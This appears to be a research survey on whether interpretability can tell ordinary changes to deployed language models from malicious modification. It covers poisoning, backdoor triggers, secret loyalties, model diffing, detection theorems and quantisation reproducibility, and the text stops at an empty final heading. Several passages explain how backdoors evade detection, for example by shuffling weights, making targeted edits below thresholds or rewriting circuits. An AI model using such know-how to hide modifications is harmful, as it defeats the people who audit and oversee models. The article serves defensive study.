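# Using interpretability to tell ordinary change from malicious modification in deployed AI models

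## What changes in a deployed model, and what makes a change unauthorised

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the companies that run one for the public keep changing it. They train it further, compress it, move it to other chips and rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation. Someone without permission can also change it, for instance so that it writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output, might help distinguish routine changes from tampering. If it can, a company could check a new version of its model roughly as it checks a software update.

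### What there is to change

Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes with those weights as it turns an input into an output, so they differ from request to request. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform activations step by step. Nobody wrote those algorithms, so the weight file has no lines of code to inspect for a suspicious change. In most current language models, the activations for each token (a word or a piece of one) form a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes that list as input and adds its own result to it.

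Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with k rows and d columns, the adapter is a product BA, where B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than k or d. With k = d = 4,096 and r = 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

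A developer can keep an adapter in its own file or merge it into the model. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the merged matrix as W + BA. The merged file has the same size and layout as the original, and nothing in it marks what was added.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. This rounds the weights, so nearly all of them change slightly. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message, with instructions on tone, length or forbidden subjects. A new system prompt changes the model's activations and answers but not its weights.

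### Ordinary causes and malicious ones

Many ordinary changes are deliberate. A developer fine-tunes a new version, merges an adapter, quantises the weights, revises the system prompt or adjusts a setting such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Other changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of poor answers from the company's Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, which creates more opportunities for bugs. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs, and a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug in the step that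 selects the most likely next tokens.

That compiler bug behaved as most people would expect sabotage to behave. It appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together) and in certain model configurations, and its effects changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Deliberate changes can also go wrong without any bug. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to let users resume idle sessions faster, but a bug in the feature kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words, and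 one of its later evaluations showed a 3% drop. The software developer Willison (2026) attributed the problems to the surrounding software, not the models. Comparing weight files would therefore have shown no difference, although the product had changed. In both episodes Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

The first method of malicious modification is poisoning the training data. An attacker slips examples into the data for pre-training (the long first phase of training) or fine-tuning, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this the main route of attack in their policy report *AI Integrity*. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare phrase, or a combination that the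 developer's tests would probably never include, such as American-style code together with a particular company's name. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

An attacker who can reach the model itself has more direct options. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attempts to modify a trained model directly "model poisoning". It also describes a supply-chain variant, in which a supplier delivers a model or component that is already poisoned. Someone with access to storage can replace the weight file, and someone with access to the configuration can rewrite the system prompt, as happened to xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

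Almost all of these attacks can be carried out with techniques that developers use routinely. TrojNN, an attack in NIST's catalogue, derives a trigger from a trained network and then fine-tunes the network on data containing that trigger. Methods that edit a single fact in a model's weights work equally well for correcting an outdated fact and planting a false one.

| Technique | A use with permission | A use without permission |
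|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, full or with an adapter | Teaching a support assistant about new products | Training in a trigger that brings out insecure code |
| Direct edit of the weights | Correcting an outdated fact | Planting a false one |
| Replacing the weight file | Releasing a new version, or going back to an old one | Storing a backdoored copy under the old name |
| Rewriting the system prompt | Asking for shorter answers | Adding an order to favour a political view |
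| Changing the serving software | Speeding up the choice of the next token | Sending selected customers to another model |

So a finding such as "someone fine-tuned this model with a rank-16 adapter" provides very little evidence about whether the model was tampered with. The content of the change provides more, but it isn't conclusive.

### Three questions

Whether a model changed, what the change does, and whether it was authorised are separate questions that need different evidence. People often confuse them because in the frightening examples an intruder alters the model without permission and the alteration does harm.

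Comparing bytes or checking a digital signature shows whether a weight file has changed, without interpretability. It is harder to tell whether the deployed product has changed, because prompts, settings and compilers count too. Interpretability is suited to finding out what a change does. The effects range from nothing noticeable, to what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage (a loss of ability that ordinary benchmarks should catch), to what they call subversion (the model works for the attacker).

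Whether a change is authorised depends on who made it and with what permission. Suppose two engineers at the same company run the same fine-tuning job with the same data and settings, and the resulting files match bit for bit, but only one engineer had approval. Every interpretability method, however advanced, computes its result from the weights and some inputs, so it must return the same result for both files. It can't show which file was authorised, because the files differ only in their history, which the weights don't record.

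Internal evidence can still bear on authorisation indirectly, in the way that any evidence bears on a hypothesis:

odds of an unauthorised change after a finding = odds before × P(finding | unauthorised) / P(finding | authorised)

If an examiner finds a hidden phrase that makes a bank's assistant disclose account numbers, that finding is far more likely under malicious modification than under ordinary change, because no approved project would plausibly produce it. Shorter answers are about equally likely under either. To estimate how likely a finding is under ordinary change, the examiner needs change logs and approvals that show what the company's staff normally do to their models. Without those records, the examiner has to guess.

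A company's authorised changes might leave a recognisable style. If every approved fine-tuning run uses the same recipe, it seems right that a change made with a different one will stand out, which may help catch an outsider. This method fails against an insider who uses the company's own pipeline, and it requires somebody to keep a record of the approved recipe outside the model.

Interpretability researchers have met the same limit in practice. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a comparison of openly available models that found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two models from Chinese developers. Turning the feature down made one of them, Qwen3-8B, willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. This is good evidence of what the feature does, but Anthropic states that the method "does not determine" where such features come from. The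 developers may have trained the behaviour in on purpose, or it may have come in unnoticed with the data. The method therefore cannot show whether the behaviour was intended, let alone authorised.

A harmful change can be authorised. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or prone to flattering and agreeing with its users. Anthropic calls the change concerning and thinks a comparison with the previous version could possibly have flagged it before release, though nobody has shown that it would have. Even a perfect flag would have shown only what the change does, not whether it was authorised. A detector that treated harm as proof of tampering would have wrongly classified OpenAI's own update as tampering.

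A change can also be unauthorised without being malicious. Suppose an engineer who wants to save memory skips the required review and replaces the production model with an 8-bit copy whose answers barely differ. Someone who examines the weights would find ordinary quantisation and have no reason to object to its effects. The company still has a serious problem, because someone replaced its model without permission and nobody noticed, and the next person to do so may intend harm. Only the access records and the signature on the file would reveal that the change was unauthorised.

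The meaning of "authorised" is less clear near the top of an organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and its examples of such an actor include an executive at an AI company. An executive may well have the formal power to approve the change, so a malicious modification can have all the required approvals. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a concealed change violates integrity even if the person who made it was entitled to make changes.

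### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher collects activations h from examples with some property, say true statements, and from examples without it, then fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. Probes take little compute and are often accurate. Sharkey and colleagues warn that they detect correlations rather than causal variables, so a probe for lying may instead detect the topics of the lies in its training data. Probing also requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, which is difficult when the concern is an unknown backdoor.

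The logit lens translates an internal direction into words. In its final step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to activations from a middle layer, or to the difference between two models' activations, and ranks the tokens by score. If the top tokens are "invoice", "payment" and "account", this suggests that the direction has to do with billing. The list can also be gibberish, because training doesn't require middle layers to use the same format as the final layer.

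A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding concepts in a model without specifying them in advance. It relies on the finding, summarised in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), that language models represent many recognisable concepts as directions in activation space, called features. A model appears to hold more features than it has neurons, so most features are spread over several neurons and overlap. The SAE is a small network that converts an activation vector a into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then reconstructs the original vector as W_dec·f + b_dec. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.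 SAEs are hard to use for comparing two models because, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out, SAEs trained separately learn separate sets of features, and there is no direct way to match them.

Crosscoders avoid that problem by training on both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a crosscoder that computes one shared list of features from both models' activations, then rebuilds each model's activations from that list with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has one decoder vector per model. Similar vector lengths indicate that the models share the feature, while a length near zero for the earlier model indicates that only the later one has it. Lindsey and colleagues call their results on comparing models very preliminary, and they could not interpret many of the features.

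Their paper also gives the usual reason for comparing models. Programmers rarely reread a whole program after an update. They read the "diff", the list of lines that changed, and Lindsey and colleagues hope to review a model's safety in the same way, by looking at what has changed since a previously deployed version. The paper credits OpenAI's Clarity team, which co-author Chris Olah had led, with first posing the problem of "model diffing" in 2018. Evan Hubinger's forum post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) brought the phrase to a wider readership. It describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. LessWrong's short entry *Model Diffing* traces the term to that post and its popularity to the crosscoder paper.

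Comparing two versions of a model is similar to comparing two versions of a program, but current methods are less capable than the comparison suggests. A programmer's diff consists of lines in a language the reviewer can read, whereas full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly. A reviewer can't understand the change from a list of billions of small numbers, so it has to be described in terms of features instead. A diff of two models also lacks the author's name, stated purpose and approval record that come with each change in a well-run software project.

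### What the examiner has

The best-placed examiner has the weights of both the suspect model and a trusted reference model. A developer checking its own release has both, as does a company that downloads a modified version of an openly published model, because it can also download the original. All the tools above apply, and comparing the models filters out most of what they have in common, including any backdoor the reference already had. This gap matters because Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned pre-training data among the main routes of attack, and pre-training comes before any version that a developer would keep as a reference.

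Other examiners have the suspect model's weights but no earlier copy. They can still run probes, the logit lens and SAEs, but they have to rely on their own assumptions about what a normal model looks like inside, and any oddity they find could be a sign of an unauthorised change.

Customers who reach a model over the internet usually see only its outputs, and according to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest*, most third-party auditors are also limited to queries. Without access to activations, neither group can use interpretability in the sense meant here. Even a changed answer to an identical question proves little. In the comments under the post by evhub, Gabriel Goh, then a member of the Clarity team, wrote that a network's outputs are nearly impossible to reproduce exactly because of the way computers round numbers. A customer who establishes a lasting difference still can't tell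 from the outputs whether it comes from new weights, a new line in the system prompt or a request that went to the wrong server.

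## What theory says can and cannot be told apart

An examiner who can read every weight still has to decide which of two processes produced the suspect model. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. Under the first hypothesis, the model came from the company's honest process, which uses approved data and an approved training recipe. Under the second, someone tampered with that process or its result. Because training involves randomness, either process could have produced many different models, so each hypothesis corresponds to a probability distribution over models, P₀ for the honest process and P₁ for the tampered one.

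The overlap between the two distributions limits how well anyone can do. If both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, then

lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − TV(P₀, P₁))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of models. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) both derive bounds of this form. Suppose 20% of honest models and 80% of tampered ones contain a certain feature, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.6, and no rule does better than calling every model with the feature tampered, which is wrong 20% of the time. For the two engineers whose files matched bit for bit, the distance is zero and the best error rate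 is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Interpretability can bring an examiner closer to this limit by making a relevant difference visible, but it can't beat the limit.

### Why the honest distribution is usually missing

Without P₀, the examiner can't say whether an oddity is rare among honest models. The direct way to estimate P₀ is to repeat the honest training many times, which is practical only for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The computation required limited the study to models of at most 410 million parameters. On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy and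 had sudden spikes in their training loss, though nobody had tampered with them.

Ten honest runs don't support a strong conclusion. Even if a suspect model looks stranger than all ten, an eleventh honest run would have a 1 in 11 chance of doing the same. An examiner who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% from this ranking needs 99 honest runs. Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat than pre-training, so a developer with a reference model and a recorded recipe could perhaps collect that many. But those runs would cover only one fine-tuning job, and P₀ also has to include the next approved job, which may use new data for a new purpose.

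P₁ is also a problem, since attackers don't announce their methods. Pichler and colleagues study attackers who poison part of the training data, and ask whether a detector could work without any assumptions about the attack. Their detector has the training data and exact knowledge of what clean data look like, which is more than a real examiner has. Even so, if the number of possible data items is unlimited, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, a detector can in principle be guaranteed to do better, but guaranteeing an error rate of 10% on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, would take at least 10⁹⁴² training examples. These are worst-case results for detectors meant to catch any attack. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors built for particular kinds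 of attack can work, and several do.

The honest distribution is known exactly for a related question, which is whether two models began from separate random starting weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their method uses the fact that hidden units, the intermediate numbers inside a layer, are interchangeable at the start of training. Standard training methods treat all of them alike, so a copy of the finished model with its hidden units shuffled was just as likely an outcome as the model itself. The examiner makes, say, 99 shuffled copies and compares each with the second model. If the two models are independent, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of resembling the second model more than every copy does. Using tests based on this idea, Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. They could still detect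 one model's descent from Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training.

This gives the examiner an exact answer about ancestry, but it doesn't help detect tampering, because a harmless fine-tune and a backdoored one both descend from the reference model.

### Different weights, same function

Shuffling hidden units also shows why the size of a weight change is a poor measure of the change in behaviour. In many language models, part of each layer computes

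f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If someone reorders the rows of G and U and reorders the columns of D to match, the intermediate numbers change places but the output stays the same for every input. Ten hidden units allow 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. Doubling a row of U and halving the matching column of D also leaves the function unchanged. Two weight files can therefore be far apart, number by number, and behave identically.

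A tiny change can also matter a great deal. Suppose a model scores the token "refuse" at 5.01 and "approve" at 5.00, and always picks the token with the higher score. A weight change that lowers the score for "refuse" by 0.02 makes the model pick "approve" instead.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle a model's units, so the distance from a reference model may still indicate how much training took place. But an attacker can shuffle the units afterwards, and Zhu and colleagues note that this defeats their exact test. They built a second test that withstands shuffling by first matching the units of the two models. In experiments its results behave like exact probabilities, but this has not been proved.

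### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Two theorems show that, for certain kinds of model, even complete access to the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can backdoor two families of simple classifier with one hidden layer so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from honestly trained ones, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some deep feedforward networks can carry backdoors that no test reliably detects, however much computing power it uses. This proof assumes that the inputs are discrete, that the first layer is a frozen random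 matrix that compresses them, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

Neither theorem covers large language models produced by ordinary training, which normally updates the first layer and doesn't enforce the limits that Bogdanov and colleagues place on later ones. An earlier result does extend to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it requires even honestly trained models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The backdoor in their own theorem lets the trainer alter an input substantially while barely changing the output, whereas the usual worry about language models is a backdoor such as a phrase that makes the model write insecure code.

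Both theorems are about what an attacker could do with a carefully designed method, so they don't imply that a backdoor from poisoned documents or a quick fine-tune is equally well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their standard of undetectability, because statistical defences against it already exist. For language models, the theorems are a good reason to distrust any promise of a universal detector, but they are little help in estimating the chance of catching a particular backdoor.

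Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss checking the training, so that no one has to detect tampering in the finished model. The trainer would prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with randomness it couldn't rig. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, and the approach doesn't yet cover cases where the customer pays the supplier to choose the training method.

### A game that the defender can win

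*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) makes the defender's task easier in one respect. The defender judges a single input when the model receives it, as in mechanistic anomaly detection, instead of judging the whole model in advance.

The game uses a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the functions a given network design can compute. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an honest function f from F and a distribution D of inputs. A random draw from D then gives the trigger, x\*. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from F that differs from f on x\* but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on further random inputs, and must decide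 which pair it received. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method of defense gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it might start with a function that has one odd exception and "insert a backdoor" by removing the exception. The defender could not tell which version came first.

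How rare a backdoor has to be for the defender to win depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that answer 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best confidence approaches 100% exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

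If F can label d inputs in every possible way, the attacker can flip the answer on one of them and leave the rest alone, and the result looks just as normal as the original. The two functions then disagree on 1/d of these inputs. An attacker limited to a much smaller disagreement has to choose a function that is unusual for its class, which the defender can exploit.

The general method takes exponential time. It becomes practical, in the theoretical sense of running in polynomial time, if F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a fast algorithm can use random labelled examples of any function in F to produce, with high probability, a close approximation of that function. In the argument that follows, f′ and x′ are the function and input that the defender receives.

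1. The defender draws slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with f′. If ε is one in a million, that is about 200,000 inputs.
2. Even if f′ is the backdoored function, the sample has at most a 1 in 5 chance of including an input where f\* and f disagree. Otherwise every label is the one that the honest f would have given.
3. The defender runs the learning algorithm on the sample and gets a new function, h. With honest labels, h approximates f, whichever function the defender received.
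4. The trigger came from the same distribution as the sample, and the attacker didn't choose it. So h very probably gives the honest answer on it, h(x\*) = f(x\*).
5. The defender compares h(x′) with f′(x′). An honest function will usually agree with h. A backdoored function will usually disagree, because f\*(x\*) differs from f(x\*) by the rules of the game.
6. A 1 in 5 chance of a contaminated sample is too high, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Enough votes make this source of error as small as the defender likes.

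Voting doesn't remove the learner's mistakes, because every vote is on the same input, and the learner may get a hard input wrong each time. The learner has to be accurate before voting, which takes a large sample. But a larger sample is also more likely to include a disagreement, so the proof works only when ε is small enough that a sample large enough for accuracy is still unlikely to include one. Activation-matched fine-tuning, a practical method tested on language models, resembles this argument.

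The guarantee seems hard to extend to real attacks on language models, because attackers choose their triggers and nobody has shown that the functions a large language model can compute are efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the class of all reasonably small logic circuits is not efficiently defendable. A rich enough function class can therefore contain backdoors that no fast defender can detect, even when given the trigger.

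Christiano and colleagues' result on decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, is more encouraging for interpretability. The defender only has to check how many questions the tree asked before it answered. If inputs are uniformly random, a given endpoint 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 endpoints therefore sends at most about one input in a million that deep, whereas a rare backdoor needs a deep endpoint in either the original or the altered tree. The defender looks at how the function reached its answer and doesn't have to learn anything. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and regret that so few examples exist. They also use logic formulas to warn that the same backdoored function can be written so that an intermediate value becomes active only on the trigger, or so that no single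 step ever receives an unusual pattern of inputs. A detector that looks for rare internal events would catch only the first version.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that works well can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious models are presumably rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of those and flags 1% of harmless models. Among 100,000 models, 100 are malicious and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

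share of alarms that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·a)

where p is the share of malicious models, c the share of those that the detector catches, and a the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

Catching more malicious models barely helps. If a detector caught all of them, with the false-alarm rate still at 1%, 9% of its alarms would be correct instead of 8%. The probability of tampering before the alarm matters much more. If it is already 1 in 10, based on access logs, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.

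Demonstrating a low false-alarm rate also requires many harmless models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 of them without an alarm. Getting no alarms on 50 harmless models, the number of runs in the PolyPythias collection, would only show that the rate is below about 6%. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all the defences in the literature had been tried only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

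Testing a model through its outputs has a different weakness, which is that the tester may never hit the trigger. Srivastava calculates that if a backdoor responds to a share ε of the test inputs, a tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε random queries to hit it with probability 1 − η. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3 million queries, and the tester still has to recognise the bad answer. A trigger that is a specific ten-word phrase would be far rarer.

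## Measurements of ordinary change

A detector's false alarm rate depends on how much harmless models differ from one another. The smallest harmless differences come from rounding. Users would rarely notice them, but they are enough to cause a false alarm in the simplest check, a bit-by-bit comparison of two files.

### The exact check

A cryptographic hash is a short code, often 64 characters long, that a program computes from a whole file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or company. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

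If the hash of a downloaded weight file matches the signed one, the file is the one the developer approved. No interpretability method provides this much certainty. The check has practically no false alarms and detects a change to even one weight among billions. A valid signature is also evidence of authorisation, because only someone with the secret key could have produced it.

A valid signature doesn't show that the file was good when the developer signed it. If someone had already planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer signs the backdoor too. The signature also doesn't cover anything outside the signed files, such as the compiler that caused one of Anthropic's faults in 2025. And it is not valid for a copy that someone else quantises later, because quantising changes the bytes and therefore the hash.

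*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied quantised copies. People who run a language model on their own computer typically download a quantised version with about 4 bits per weight, often in GGUF, the file format of the free program llama.cpp. A third party usually makes this version and can sign it, but the signature only proves who made the file, and a dishonest maker can also sign a backdoored copy.

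An outsider can check a quantised file by repeating the quantisation on the signed original and comparing hashes. Much ordinary software can already be checked this way. Over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, come out identical when rebuilt.

### Rebuilding quantised downloads

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a weight file. They checked one file per repository, and none had enough information in its header and accompanying description for an outsider to rebuild it bit for bit. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the files, and 19 descriptions named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the full build environment (the compiler, chip type and arithmetic settings). This is partly because GGUF has no field for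 that information.

An outsider can still guess the settings a publisher leaves out. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from a publisher that discloses more than most, taking a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing settings: a list of which weight matrices get extra bits and a compiler option for rounding. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual kind in desktop computers. The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release and matched none of the six configurations they tried.

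On an arm64 processor, the kind in recent Apple computers, only five of the eight matched. Two of the extra failures were harmless even by a strict standard, because the rebuilt files used different codes for blocks of zeros but represented the same numbers.

Many quantisers first calibrate by running the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated the calibration for one model with the same text and reproduced none of the 186 sets of values exactly, although the typical error was only about 0.006%. Quantising with their values changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). An outsider therefore can't make an equivalent file of calibration values and needs the publisher's own.

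### Rounding differences between machines

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a calculation can depend on when they round. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding the product before subtracting gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088. Some processors can multiply and add in one step with a single rounding, and the second missing setting was the compiler's choice of whether to use that step.

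In llama.cpp's 4-bit format, each weight is roughly a small whole number multiplied by a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights. The program searches for the scale that best reproduces the block. When two scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, and the weights in the block then shift slightly. Liu and Tsai found that the same program on the same machine produced the same file in all ten repeats of each of 16 configurations, and that files differed only between builds.

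The same rounding makes a running model's outputs hard to reproduce exactly, and identical weight files can give slightly different activations on different hardware.

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a harmless change of build altered 0.22% of the 4-bit weights. The median altered weight moved by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. Liu and Tsai simulated tampering by choosing weights uniformly at random and raising or lowering each one's integer value by one. This moved the median altered weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far. To distinguish tampering from harmless changes, they therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

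If the examiner knew which two builds to compare, the count could reliably reveal tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights. But harmless differences varied about tenfold between pairs of builds, and in the worst pair 0.19% of the weights moved past the threshold. An examiner who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to allow for differences that large, so the count separates scattered tampering from rounding only above about 0.2% of the weights. About two million altered weights could therefore go undetected. This detection limit rises with every additional build environment the examiner has to allow for. An attacker who deliberately chooses which weights to change can escape detection by this count altogether.

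The 0.2% figure is based on five pairs of builds of one model. One published file that was not used to set the threshold also triggered no alarm, which is reassuring, but a single file is far too little evidence to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Removing the variation is better than measuring it. When Liu and Tsai switched off the single-rounding step, all four types of file they tested came out identical on both kinds of processor. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. Because the tested builds then have one correct output, even a targeted change produces a wrong hash. Comparing hashes still can't catch an attacker who prepares the original weights to turn malicious only after an honest quantisation, because the rebuilt file will match.

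### What quantisation does to features

Quantisation itself changes a model much more than the choice of compiler does. In its simplest form, called round-to-nearest, the program divides each weight w by a step size s, rounds to a whole number and multiplies back:

new weight = s × round(w / s), where s = largest weight in the group / largest whole number available

The largest whole number is 7 with 4 bits and 127 with 8 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 at 4 bits and 0.2315 at 8 bits.

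Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how quantisation affects features. He ran published sparse autoencoders (SAEs), without retraining them, on the activations of the original and quantised versions of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using the same text for both versions. He then computed the correlation between each feature's strength in the original model and its strength in the quantised one. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

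| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Surviving | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

As a control, Duan compared the unmodified Pythia model with itself, and every feature survived, so the losses come from the rounding. But the survival rate depends a good deal on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survived with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95.

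A detector that flagged every shifted feature would be useless here, since it would flag about half of Gemma's features after routine compression to 6 bits. Duan stresses that perplexity can miss the damage, because at 7 bits it improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. The perplexity comparison seems less reliable than the feature counts. The unmodified Gemma had a perplexity of 459 under his main method and 46 under another, while Liu and Tsai measured about 11 for a smaller, quantised model on text from the same collection. Perplexities of different models aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that his text windows or settings made the model perform worse.

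Duan also found that features that never become very active are the most easily damaged, which is more useful to an examiner. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Pruning, which compresses a model by deleting its smallest weights, damaged largely the same features. An examiner could therefore predict roughly how compression should change a model and look for changes that don't fit, such as strong features that shifted while weak ones stayed the same. The idea is reasonable, but Duan didn't test any malicious modifications.

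He also simulated only round-to-nearest quantisation, and methods that choose their scales more carefully may do less damage. He did not test whether blurred features change what a model does. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) gives some evidence that ordinary quantisation can have odd, specific effects. Heavily quantised small models kept using rare words but got much worse at defining them. The paper proposes, but does not test, the explanation that single features stay usable while combinations of many blurred ones fail.

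### What harmless fine-tuning changes

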